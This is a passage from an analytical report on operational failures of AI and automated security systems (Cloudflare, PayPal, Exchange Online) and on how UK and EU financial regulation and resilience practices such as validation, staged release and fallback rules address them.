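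Cloudflare says that the same faulty file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is a prediction, since the company describes a drill for emergency access but no trial of the failure itself. It is more convincing for the new proxy, which crashed, than for the old one, which produced zero scores. A gradual release can easily reveal a crash, but it would reveal the zero scores only if Cloudflare also monitored the scores or the share of visitors that sites blocked.

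Both fallbacks also weaken protection against bots. A model with an old feature file will be slower to recognise new bots, and a network that lets unscored traffic through admits all of them. A news site would probably accept that for an hour, but a bank whose login page was under attack might prefer to show an error. Cloudflare says it chose between failing open and failing closed case by case.

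### PayPal: one filter open, the next one closed

PayPal often collects payments from German customers by sending direct debit requests to their banks, and it normally screens these requests for fraud first. In late August 2025, this screening reportedly failed, but PayPal kept sending the requests. The banks' own systems flagged millions of them as suspicious, and several banks stopped PayPal payments on Monday 25 August.

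Much of this account comes from a report in the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* summarises that report and includes statements from the parties. PayPal later blamed an error in a system update on 23 and 24 August, according to *PayPal Credits Affected German Users €10 as Banks Flag Suspicious Debits* from the news aggregator Particle.news. The evidence is stronger for some of the main claims than for others.

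| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| A temporary service interruption affected certain transactions | PayPal |
| It directly affected under 5% of German users | PayPal, according to Particle.news |
| Unauthorised PayPal debits had a "significant impact" on payments, particularly in Germany | The German savings banks' association |
| The fraud filter failed completely or largely | Süddeutsche Zeitung, without named sources |
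| Banks stopped more than €10 billion | Süddeutsche Zeitung, without named sources |
| Banks stopped between hundreds of millions and billions of euros | An anonymous banking source, speaking to Reuters |

PayPal's public statements therefore support the claim that something went wrong after an update, but not that its filter let everything through. The two estimates of the amount could differ by a factor of more than ten. Neither is an estimate of the amount stolen, because the banks stopped legitimate payments along with suspicious ones.

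None of these sources establishes that the filter used AI, though it may well have, since large payment companies commonly use machine learning to detect fraud. But if an update switched the filter off, its accuracy didn't matter, and the same debits would have gone through a filter built from fixed rules.

If the press reports are right, PayPal's filter failed open, passing unchecked debits to the banks, which failed closed and blocked good debits along with bad. The banks' checks ran on separate software, so PayPal's faulty update didn't disable them, and they probably prevented some fraud. But the banks couldn't quickly tell the good debits from the bad, and some halted all PayPal activity for a time, according to TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions*.

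The disruption mainly affected shops. Particle.news' *PayPal Payments Disruption Eases In Germany After Banks Block Suspicious Direct Debits* reports that merchants had to wait for their money while it stayed with customers, and that the large retailer Otto temporarily stopped accepting PayPal. The Paypers (2025) reports that PayPal transactions were back to normal for savings bank customers by Tuesday 26 August. PayPal still had outstanding debits, which it aimed to process by 5 September, according to Particle.news' *PayPal Outage Fallout*, and customers were still receiving late notices about failed payments.

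Criminals took advantage of the confusion by sending bank customers messages with 72-hour deadlines or warnings of debt collection, which led to websites that stole passwords. The messages were probably easier to believe because customers were also receiving genuine notices about failed payments. A bank's fraud team could therefore face a new wave of scams while still working through the backlog from the original failure.

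### Exchange Online: a model and a rule that made the same mistake

Between 25 April and 1 May 2025, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, sent legitimate messages from Gmail accounts to the junk folder. According to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*, Microsoft attributed this to a machine-learning model that flagged the messages because they were too similar to those used in spam attacks. Both that article and BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) report that engineers fixed the problem by restoring the previous version of the model.

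A few days earlier, a machine-learning model had flagged emails from Adobe for the same reason. That incident lasted about two days, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*.

The AI itself caused this failure, which was a case of silent degradation. Microsoft didn't explain why the model started making this mistake. The earlier version solved the problem, so the cause was probably an update to the model rather than a change in the email people were sending.

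Users had trouble recognising the pattern. In *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*, a thread on Microsoft's community forum, an administrator described a Gmail message that the filter delivered to one recipient but quarantined for another. A test email to a single colleague could therefore have arrived and given false reassurance.

In a longer incident that began on 5 February 2026, Exchange Online marked legitimate emails as phishing for a week and held them in quarantine, a storage area that recipients may never check. According to Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026), the cause was an updated rule for judging the web addresses in messages.

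The news report *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026) adds details from Microsoft's preliminary review. A logic error in rules meant to catch new password-stealing attacks had flagged thousands of harmless web addresses, and further bugs in Microsoft's security software then delayed the rollback. The faulty rules also gave security teams false alerts to investigate, warning administrators that users had clicked on malicious links when the links were safe.

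Customers could do little about the wrongly blocked emails. They can normally list trusted senders or domains, but a "high confidence phishing" verdict overrides most of these settings, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails*. Some organisations rerouted their email or phoned partners to check whether messages had arrived. Without the override, an employee might let in a real attack by trusting the wrong sender, but the override also removes a defence against the filter's own mistakes. In the Gmail incident, however, Microsoft said that customers may have been able to use such settings to keep messages out of the junk folder.

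Some coverage nevertheless blamed AI for the February incident. Rankiteo's *Microsoft Exchange Online Erroneously Flags Legitimate Emails as Phishing* (2026), which draws on the website Cyber Press, names a newly deployed anti-spam rule but gives the root cause as "an overly aggressive machine learning model". It presents the case as an example of the risks of AI security tools. Its data record classifies the incident as a cyberattack, so anyone compiling statistics from it would count one faulty rule as both an AI failure and an attack.

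The timing may explain part of the mistake. Rankiteo wrote on about 10 February, before Microsoft's review. In an early statement, quoted in Okemwa (2026), *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing*, Microsoft mentioned "ever-evolving criteria" for spotting suspicious messages, which a reader could easily take to mean a model that learns.

The two main incidents allow a rough comparison between AI and an older method in the same service. The model's mistake lasted a little over six days, and the rule's lasted about seven and a half. Other Microsoft filters have made similar mistakes, though the reports don't mention AI. In September 2025, an anti-spam service blocked harmless web addresses that contained other addresses, according to Microsoft's *MO1148487*. In mid-2024, the phishing filter misread domain creation dates, according to IBTimes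 UK.

These cases can't show whether models or rules fail more often. Microsoft didn't disclose how many customers either main incident affected.

### A week of outages and a search for one cause

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, seven well-known organisations had technical failures. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collected the explanations.

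| Date | Organisation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365 | A server upgrade, and a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer |
| 13 November | US Federal Aviation Administration | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A system outage, with no further cause given |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
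| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A "technical issue" |
| 17 November | US National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance; an official also blamed security patches |

The US government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that neither AI nor AI agents had caused its own failure. Yet the headline of Mathis (2026), *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, published on 18 November, presupposed that AI had played a role. Two weeks later, the headline of a commentary by Goldstein (2026), *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, still raised the possibility that AI was involved, although according to its summary the outages weren't attacks.

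AI was indirectly connected to at least one outage, although the AI itself had worked correctly. It had recently helped to find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations were hurrying to install patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, expects more such failures as AI agents find vulnerabilities and companies rush to fix them.

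Several failures can fall in the same week by chance, without a common cause. If outages large enough for national news happened independently, at an average of three a week, seven or more would fall in the same week about 3% of the time, or nearly twice a year. The real average is unknown, and reporters look harder for outages once they have noticed a cluster. Marriott's sign-in problems would probably have received less attention in a month with fewer outages.

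Cloudflare's engineers had made the same mistake on a smaller scale a year earlier, when their status page failed by coincidence and they suspected an attacker. They could test that suspicion against their own logs, whereas newspaper readers must rely on what the companies choose to explain.

### What it means to blame AI

"Caused by AI" can describe different kinds of events. In the Gmail incident, a model gave wrong answers. At Cloudflare, the software that supplied a model with its features failed. At the NSA, by Clayton's account, staff were repairing a kind of weakness that AI had helped to expose. At Microsoft in November 2026, the company's AI assistant, Copilot, was among the services that the outage interrupted. A database that records every event involving AI could include all four.

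One way to separate these failures is by whether they would still have happened if a simpler method had done the model's job. The Cloudflare failure probably would have, provided the simpler method also received a new file every five minutes. With a simpler method, the Gmail messages would probably have reached their inboxes, though a different filter might have made some other mistake. The PayPal failure can't be classified yet because the type of filter isn't public.

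Whether the fault lies in the model or in the software around it affects which repair makes sense. If Cloudflare had blamed the model's accuracy, it might have spent months collecting better examples of bots, and the next oversized file would still have crashed the proxy. If Microsoft had treated the Gmail incident as a server fault and only restarted the machines, the model would have kept marking the same messages as spam.

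### Mechanisms without rates

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of failure can happen outside a laboratory. In Cloudflare's outage, a security component stopped the traffic it was meant to protect, and people logging back in caused a new disruption after the repair. Such cases can also help with planning. For example, a bank could test what its own payment system does when a model's feature file is too long, or when a partner suddenly sends unscreened transactions.

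The failures at Cloudflare, PayPal and Exchange Online all seem to have started with a change the operator itself made. None began with a new attack, unusual customers or a surge in traffic. Cloudflare's surge of logins came later, as a consequence.

The public cases probably include too many faulty updates and too few attacks, so they don't show that updates are the greater danger. Engineers have records of when an update went out, and if service recovers when they reverse it, they have good evidence that it caused the failure. Successful frauds come to light late, and banks have reason to keep them quiet.

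A dramatic case also can't show how often systems fail. Cloudflare called this outage its worst since 2019. At one file every five minutes, its systems would produce about 105,000 feature files a year, and nearly all of them presumably cause no trouble. Failures are therefore extremely rare as a share of files, but this one disrupted much of a global network for about three hours. Cloudflare's account doesn't include the number of people whom sites on the old proxy blocked as bots.

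## Surveys, interviews and supervisory reviews

Public case reports cover only the failures that someone chose to describe. In a survey, all the firms answer the same questions, including those with nothing to report, so the results can show how widespread a problem is. But the firms are reporting on themselves, and most surveys of British finance come from the authorities that supervise those firms.

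### Bank models during the pandemic

Covid tested many models at once by changing how people shopped, borrowed and worked within weeks. In August 2020, the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. Around 35% reported that it had harmed their models' performance, according to the Bank's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021).

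The Bank received 32 replies but left out six from insurers, which were too few to represent their sector. The 35% is therefore about nine of 26 banks. Those 26 held around 88% of all UK bank assets.

Most of the banks, about 17, did not report harm. Some may not have known yet, because in August a bank could hardly tell which of the loans made that spring would fail.

The result is also a count of banks, so it doesn't show how many models suffered. The median large UK bank had 39 uses of AI in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). If a bank ran 39 models and each had an independent 1.1% chance of suffering, the bank would have about a 35% chance of having at least one to report. That would fit the survey result, but so would every model at the nine banks having suffered, which would be roughly a third of all models if the banks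 surveyed had similar numbers.

The 35% figure also doesn't separate fraud models from other models. The Bank thought the likely cause was a downturn that nobody could have forecast from economic data. That is more of a problem for models that predict loan defaults than for models that detect stolen cards. Banks could describe the effect only as small or large.

Even so, this is one of the few figures on deployed models with a known denominator. During one severe shock, a substantial minority of banks noticed harm to at least some of their models. The Bank concluded that banks needed to monitor and validate their models more continuously instead of checking them only once.

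### AI in British finance, 2024 and 2026

The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, survey the industry every two years. They published the latest results in October 2026 as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. The table combines the 2024 report with figures from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) and Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

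| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196, of which 105 completed the full survey |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems in operations and IT | 22% | 31% |
| Share of AI systems that firms rated highly material | 16% | 7% |
| Share of AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| Share of highly material systems from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |

The regulators warned that the two surveys differed in scope and respondents, so part of the rise from 75% to 86% may reflect who answered.

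A highly material system is one that the firm considers important, for example because it affects many customers. The share of such systems more than halved, but Wraight reports that their number rose. The total number of AI systems must therefore have more than doubled, with most of the increase in systems that firms consider less important. Large firms dominate these totals. The ten firms with the most systems had 43% of them, while almost half of all firms had ten or fewer.

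In the 2024 survey, 37% of firms used AI for cybersecurity and 33% used it for fraud detection, and another 31% expected to start using it for fraud detection within three years. These are shares of all respondents, including insurers and fund managers, so the figures for banks alone may be higher. Firms most often named the safety, security and robustness of the models as the biggest non-regulatory constraint on their use of AI.

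Gradient-boosted trees were the most popular type of model, accounting for 32% of uses. This supports Zeng and colleagues' remark that banks commonly use them, and limits what a bank can learn from attacks on neural networks.

### How much the software decides alone

In 2026, 80% of the firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, and another 14% planned to do so within a year. According to DIGIT, only 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy, while 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for some actions. No more than 9% let agents do sensitive work such as starting payments, or planned to within the coming year.

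The 2024 survey also put full autonomy at 2%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 2024 survey counted uses of AI and the 2026 figure counts firms. A firm with one broadly autonomous agent among a hundred systems would count in full in 2026 but hardly at all in 2024.

The figures on agents can be falsely reassuring about fraud detection, because they may leave out conventional models that act without human approval. Few people would call a model an agent because it blocks every payment scoring 75 or more, for example. The 2024 survey covered automated decisions in general, and 55% of AI uses involved them to some degree. Of those uses, 24% were designed to involve a person when a decision was critical or ambiguous, as when a payment system sends scores between two cut-offs to an analyst.

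### Models that firms do not know well

More than half of the most important systems now come from suppliers. In the 2026 survey, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the systems they had built, but only 24% said the same of those they had bought. For bought systems, 81% relied on contracts and the supplier's assurances.

The face-check tests show that assurances can be incomplete. A system that works well in office light may reject many honest users in poor light, and a bank that accepted the supplier's figures for good conditions would find out when customers reported the problem.

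The most common difficulty in governing AI, named by 54% of respondents, was applying the usual controls to a supplier's model. Reliance on critical suppliers is already a high or severe concern for 40% of respondents, and 63% expect it to be one within three years.

In the full survey, 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and periodic reviews were no more common. In 2024, by contrast, 88% of firms using AI reported having measures such as accuracy, precision and recall for judging whether a model worked. Both results could be right, since the respondents and questions differed and a firm can measure recall before launch without tracking it afterwards. Without ongoing monitoring, a model's performance could degrade unnoticed until customers complained.

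Supervisors also talk to firms directly. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) describes three round tables held in late 2025 with smaller and UK-focused banks, global banks, and insurers. The participants supported the existing regulatory framework and said that risk management would have to change as firms adopted more complex AI. In October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and insurers, also held two sessions with chief risk officers on topics including independent validation and ongoing monitoring.

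These conversations are better evidence about the rules than about failures, because a chief risk officer has little reason to tell a supervisor, in front of competitors, that the bank's fraud model missed a new scam for a month.

### Rules for the model and rules for the service

Shelby argues that AI law and resilience law cover different things. The EU's AI Act and voluntary standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 concern whether a system is trustworthy, which includes being accurate, fair and well documented. Under them, failure means harm, bias or opacity. Resilience rules are based on the assumption that systems will fail, and concern whether the service can continue or recover quickly enough.

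Data scientists and model-risk staff usually handle the first, operational managers handle the second, and according to Shelby the two groups rarely share a register. A fraud model could therefore pass every review of its accuracy and fairness without anyone recording that card payments depend on it. Shelby describes how firms are organised but doesn't count how many fit the description. The weak monitoring in the 2026 survey is consistent with it but could have other explanations.

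The gap matters most for silent degradation, because a tolerance expressed as downtime doesn't measure it. Suppose the invented bank decides that its fraud check may be down for at most two hours, during which payments go through unchecked. A two-hour outage would let through about 75 frauds that the model would normally flag. If a new fraud method instead cuts the model's recall from 90% to 60%, an extra 300 frauds get through every day, as many as in an eight-hour outage, but the bank records no downtime.

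Shelby proposes that firms decide in advance how wrong a model's answers may become before the service counts as failed. The invented bank could set the limit at 150 extra missed frauds. If fraud is spread evenly over the day, an outage would reach that limit after four hours, and the fall in recall would reach it after twelve.

The UK rules don't seem to prevent this. By Shelby's own account, an impact tolerance can set the maximum duration or extent of a disruption, and the extent could be a number of missed frauds. The gap may therefore lie more in how firms write their tolerances than in the rules.

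Measuring the extent soon enough is harder, because labels arrive late and the bank would pass its limit well before it had most of the evidence. Shelby recommends monitoring the distribution of inputs and the calibration of scores. But checking calibration requires labels, and the drift experiments showed that monitors that track only inputs and scores can miss a new fraud method entirely. A bank would also need analysts to examine a random sample of approved payments. Even that would be slow, because with 400 missed frauds among nearly a million approved payments, analysts would find only about one in every 2,500 payments they examined.

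### What the resilience rules require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. The table lists the main duties under DORA and the British rules, as Shelby describes them.

| Rules | What they require |
|---|---|
| DORA | Firms manage the risks of their information technology, classify and report incidents, test their resilience and control the risks from suppliers. Authorities oversee critical technology suppliers. |
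| UK operational resilience rules | Firms identify their important services, set an impact tolerance for each, map what each depends on, and show that they can stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. |
| UK model risk principles | Banks manage the risks of all their models. The principles don't single out any technology, but the PRA included factors relevant to AI. |
| UK critical third parties regime | The Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and the regulators then oversee them. |

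These rules apply to AI even where they don't mention it. Under DORA, an AI system that supports a financial service is information technology like any other. The UK rules count such a system as a resource that an important service depends on, so the firm has to map it and include it in its scenarios. The UK's transition period ended in 2025, and firms must now be able to stay within their tolerances.

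### What the EU AI Act leaves out

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. Under the article, backups or fail-safe plans can help achieve robustness. But the text the EU adopted in 2024 excludes many fraud, access and security systems from the high-risk category.

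| Use that the Act lists as high-risk | Related use that falls outside |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a person is creditworthy | Detecting financial fraud |
| Identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data | Verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be |
| Safety components of critical infrastructure | Components intended solely for cybersecurity |

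The first two exclusions are in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. The third is in recital 55, part of the introductory text that guides how courts and authorities read the Act.

A bank could therefore run a loan model that has to meet Article 15 alongside a fraud model that doesn't, even if the same team built both with the same software. Article 15 also doesn't apply to a selfie check at login, but it would probably apply to a camera system that searches a crowd for people on a watchlist. Ordinary spam and bot filters aren't on the list of high-risk uses.

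Shelby reports that a provisional agreement of May 2026 postponed the main obligations for the uses in Annex III to December 2027. For a bank's fraud detector, resilience law is therefore stricter and applies sooner. A shop that runs a bot filter isn't a financial firm, so DORA and the UK financial rules don't bind it either.

### The British dispute over stress tests

In a stress test, a regulator describes a hypothetical crisis and firms work out how they would cope. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, called for AI-specific stress tests in its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026.

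The committee had received 84 written submissions over the previous year. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal news site, the regulators had told the committee that they dealt with AI problems as these occurred and that existing rules offered enough protection. The committee objected that neither the Bank nor the FCA ran AI-specific tests of cyber-attacks or market stress, and that the Treasury had not designated any major cloud or AI company as a critical third party, although the regime dated from 2024. It wanted those designations by the end of 2026, along with practical guidance from the FCA on how its consumer rules apply to AI. The law firm HFW points out that the committee can only make recommendations and has no power to impose legal obligations.

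Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach in a reply on 1 April. She listed years of work on AI, including the model risk principles and two cyber-attack scenarios that an industry group co-chaired by the Bank had published for firms to test themselves against. The evidence suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, though the risks could grow rapidly. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the Treasury replied that existing rules oblige firms to manage the risks of AI.

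The committee and the Bank were closer on stress testing than their tone suggests. Breeden agreed that it was valuable and said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. The committee was right that no such tests were running in January. The Bank had a reasonable case that an existing test with an AI scenario could work as well as a separate one.

The committee wanted the tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by automated systems, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*. For example, trading programs could deepen a fall in prices if many of them responded by selling at once. Neither side was mainly concerned with fraud detectors, and a test built around that scenario would not measure how many frauds a bank would miss if customers and criminals changed their behaviour in the same week.

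The authorities have since acted on parts of the report. The Treasury has designated four companies from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, and the regulators were due to start overseeing them on 13 July 2026. All four provide cloud services, so the designations address the risk that many firms lose the same infrastructure at once. Banks and other regulated firms are still responsible for their own contingency arrangements. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from its supervisory work.

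### The 2027 test

The Bank of England became more concerned about AI-related risks during the year. Its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concluded that growing AI capabilities were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability, and that shared technologies and suppliers were tying firms more closely together.

The Bank of England will include a scenario involving frontier AI, the most capable models, in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the exercise will examine how individual firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. The Bank is also updating CBEST, its programme of security tests based on intelligence about real attackers. In December 2026, the authorities planned to rehearse how they would coordinate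 during several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. An industry exercise in October simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider.

These exercises resemble the outages at Cloudflare and Microsoft more than silent degradation. Business Quarter describes the 2027 scenario mainly in terms of cyber incidents and interrupted services, which everyone can see. A bank's fraud team would find it harder to deal with a scenario in which every system appears to work, alerts fall by 5%, and the first unusual complaints arrive ten days later.

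A test of market shocks, which would be closer to what the committee had asked for, was less certain. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) cited unnamed people who said that AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise but no decision had been made.

### Faster repairs and useful oversight

On 19 November 2026, the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published non-binding effective practices for cyber risks related to AI. These appeared alongside a consultation on cyber resilience, open until 26 February 2027, which explains how existing requirements apply and adds no new rules.

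The regulators' main concern is that advanced AI can let attackers exploit a software flaw within hours or days instead of weeks or months, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). Firms should therefore look for weaknesses continuously, starting with internet-facing systems, and install patches automatically where they can. Many firms share the concern. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years, and 64% said finding and patching flaws had gained the most attention from management as a result.

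Hurried security changes can themselves cause outages, as one did at Cloudflare in December 2025. The regulators favour methods that install a patch without interrupting the service. These avoid planned downtime, but a faulty patch can still do damage once it is running.

The practices also cover using AI for defence. An advanced model may give different results when it assesses the same system twice, so firms need to validate its findings. Human oversight should be "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes". The last condition is hard for a fraud team to meet. When all three stresses hit the invented bank at once, its reviewers reach 31% of the alerts and can't change the outcome of the other 69%. Boards should also seek assurance that controls are well designed and will work during an incident.

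Reports of cyber incidents to the FCA were rising at the time. The number in October 2026 was the second-highest monthly total in five years and 52% above the earlier peak in May 2025. Like other incident counts, this one doesn't separate an increase in attacks from an increase in reporting, and Financial News doesn't attribute the rise to AI.

### If people had to take over

The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, published *Load-Bearing*, a broader agenda for critical infrastructure such as electricity, transport and communications, on 3 December 2026. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that adoption of AI is outpacing the ability to guard against its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats that they still struggle with. They propose applying established practices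 for introducing risky technology, and want governments and companies to act now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

Infrastructure and AI also depend on each other. A power grid may use AI to balance supply and demand, while the data centres that run the AI need power, water and telecommunications. A failure could therefore disable the tools operators need to repair it.

As a contrast, Pendleton and colleagues mention a bank whose AI model fails and sends someone an unneeded fraud alert. Failures at a water or electricity utility can be more dangerous, but the bank example understates what can happen in payments, as the PayPal disruption in Germany showed.

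The agenda's warning that people will have fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course as AI replaces human labour also applies to banks. This is a forecast, and the survey results on autonomy don't test it. They show how many firms keep a person involved in decisions, but not whether that person could do the work without the software.

In fraud detection, even skilled reviewers are limited by how many payments they can check. The invented bank handles a million payments a day, and its reviewers can check 6,500 of them, or 0.65%. If the model stopped and they had to pick payments at random, they would find six or seven of the day's 1,000 frauds, even if they never made a mistake. With the model working, the same team catches 900. For its reviewers to be useful during an outage, the bank needs another way to choose which payments they check.

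## Measures that keep a service running when its AI fails

If a bank's fraud model stops, the bank needs another way to choose which payments its reviewers check. The designer's first task, though, is to decide how wrong the model can be before someone has to step in.

### A limit on wrong answers

Shelby's proposal to limit wrong answers as well as downtime works only if a bank can measure the wrong ones in time. For the invented bank, a limit of 0.03% fraud among approved payments would distinguish a calm day (0.01%) from a day with the new fraud method (0.04%).

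Deng gives a formula for the smallest random sample that can show an error rate is below a limit, in the best case where reviewers find no errors at all:

sample size = ln(d) / ln(1 − (limit − allowance))

Here d is the accepted risk of a false assurance, and the allowance covers how much fraud may have changed since the labelled payments were made. With d at 5%, a limit of 0.03% and no allowance, the bank would need to check about 10,000 approved payments and find no fraud, which would take its whole review team a day and a half. An allowance of 0.01 percentage points raises the number of payments to about 15,000.

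Deng also tested a full version of this idea on past data, with simulated audits. Software could approve payments automatically only while the estimated fraud share among them, plus the allowance, stayed below a limit. One test used the IEEE-CIS online payments, with a 2% limit, a tenth of payments audited at random and no allowance for change. The software approved 84.4% of payments, and people had to look at 24.1%, including audits of payments the software had approved.

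In a comparison of audit rates, raising the rate from 5% to 10% cut the share of payments that people reviewed from 27% to 23%, but a rate of 30% increased it to 38%. At 5%, there was too little evidence to decide many payments automatically, so people had to decide them. At 30%, the audits themselves took up most of the reviewers' time.

The method is also sensitive to how fast fraud might change. If the bank allowed for a rise of 0.02 percentage points a day, automatic approval fell to 53% of payments, and at 0.1 points a day it fell to zero. These results assume a lenient limit of 2%, which is more than 100 times the share of European card payments that are fraudulent. At a limit of 0.1%, the software could approve none of the IEEE-CIS payments.

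Deng's method sends everything it can't approve to human reviewers, which the hypothetical bank couldn't do with a million payments a day. At such a bank, crossing the limit has to trigger a response that requires less human work, such as stricter rules for the kinds of payment under suspicion.

### Checking files and data before use

Software can inspect a new model file, rule file or batch of data before the live system loads it. The check is quick, but it can contain the same mistake as the file.

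On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, although an automated validator had approved it. The update contained hand-written detection rules, not an AI model. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the validator assumed that the program on customers' machines supplied 21 inputs for these rules, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The new file required a specific value, and computers crashed when the program tried to read the missing input. The 12 automated test cases had missed the fault because they also accepted any value for that input.

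CrowdStrike has since added several checks. Its build tools count the inputs, engineers test each new file inside the program that will read it, and the program itself blocks reads past the end of its list. Only the last check would still protect customers if the earlier ones failed.

A file can also have the right format but contain a poor model. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened during development of a payment fraud simulator. A default setting in a standard software library stopped training too early in six of ten runs. The six resulting models would have passed a check of the file's size and columns, but they ranked a random fraud above a random honest payment only 60% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the setting switched off, the average was about 95%.

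Running each new model on stored payments with known labels would expose such a fault. Comparing incoming data with last week's would reveal when a bank's software starts recording cents as euros, because the average amount would rise a hundredfold overnight. The main drawback is that a strict check will sometimes reject a good file and leave an older model in place. The case for these checks comes from incidents they would have prevented. Neither CrowdStrike nor Cloudflare reports how many bad files its checks have stopped.

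### Staged release and the last good version

In a staged release, as in the canary releases described earlier, a new version first handles a small part of the traffic while the operator keeps the old one ready. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes this way.

The Stack reports that before CrowdStrike's outage, the company tested software releases internally and on early adopters first, but its rapid threat updates skipped those steps. CrowdStrike now releases threat updates to progressively larger groups of machines, waiting to see the effects on each group before moving to the next.

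A first stage can only reveal problems that show up in a small sample. Suppose the invented bank gives a new model 1% of its traffic, or 10,000 payments a day. If the model wrongly flags twice as many honest payments as the old one, false alerts rise from 50 to 100 a day, and staff would notice within a day. If its recall is 60% instead of 90%, it catches six frauds a day instead of nine. Chance could easily produce that difference, and the missed frauds may not be discovered for weeks. The test on stored payments is therefore still necessary, because staged release protects well against crashes and surges in false alerts but poorly against missed fraud.

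Caution also has a measured cost. In the retraining experiments by Sadeghian and colleagues, a trial period for new models usually made results worse.

### Fast updates or safe ones

Security models need new information quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. If a company spends a day testing an update, every customer stays exposed for that day, including those for whom the update would have worked. CrowdStrike built its rapid updates to respond to new threats without releasing new software.

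The argument for releasing updates gradually is that a faulty update released everywhere hits all customers at once, while an attack usually hits only some. Such an update can also disable the tools needed to repair it. After two such outages, Cloudflare concluded that near-instant release is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

Whether the invented bank should release a remedy at once or in stages depends on the risk of an outage and whether a new attack is under way. A fraud method that cuts recall from 90% to 60% lets through 300 extra frauds a day. Releasing the remedy in stages over four hours would let through at most 50 more frauds than releasing it at once. A faulty update that blocked every payment for three hours would turn away about 125,000 payments. When the bank blocks everything its model flags, it turns away about 5.5 honest payments for each fraud it stops. If the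 bank accepts the same ratio here, releasing the remedy at once is worthwhile only if fewer than one such update in 450 would cause the outage. For a routine update, with no new attack under way, a four-hour delay lets through almost no extra fraud, so releasing in stages is better even if the risk of an outage is tiny.

Cloudflare splits one of its main systems into separate copies for different groups of customers. It updates the copy for free customers first, so they bear more of the risk. It sends changes quickly and often to the least critical groups, and more slowly to the most critical. Staged releases can still be frequent, since Cloudflare started the process for that system more than 50 times in one week.

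CrowdStrike lets customers choose when and where they receive threat updates. A hospital could update its office computers today and its ward computers tomorrow. If every customer waited, though, nobody would discover faults early. A vendor could also release the full update in stages but send out a few simple emergency rules immediately, as long as a bad rule can't crash the program that reads it.

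### A simpler method that takes over

If the model fails anyway, fixed rules or a simpler model can take its place. Suppose the invented bank has backup rules that flag half of all frauds and 0.6% of honest payments. On a calm day, the rules produce 6,494 alerts, just within the team's capacity of 6,500, and the reviewers catch 500 frauds. They catch 900 with the model, and would catch only six or seven by picking payments at random.

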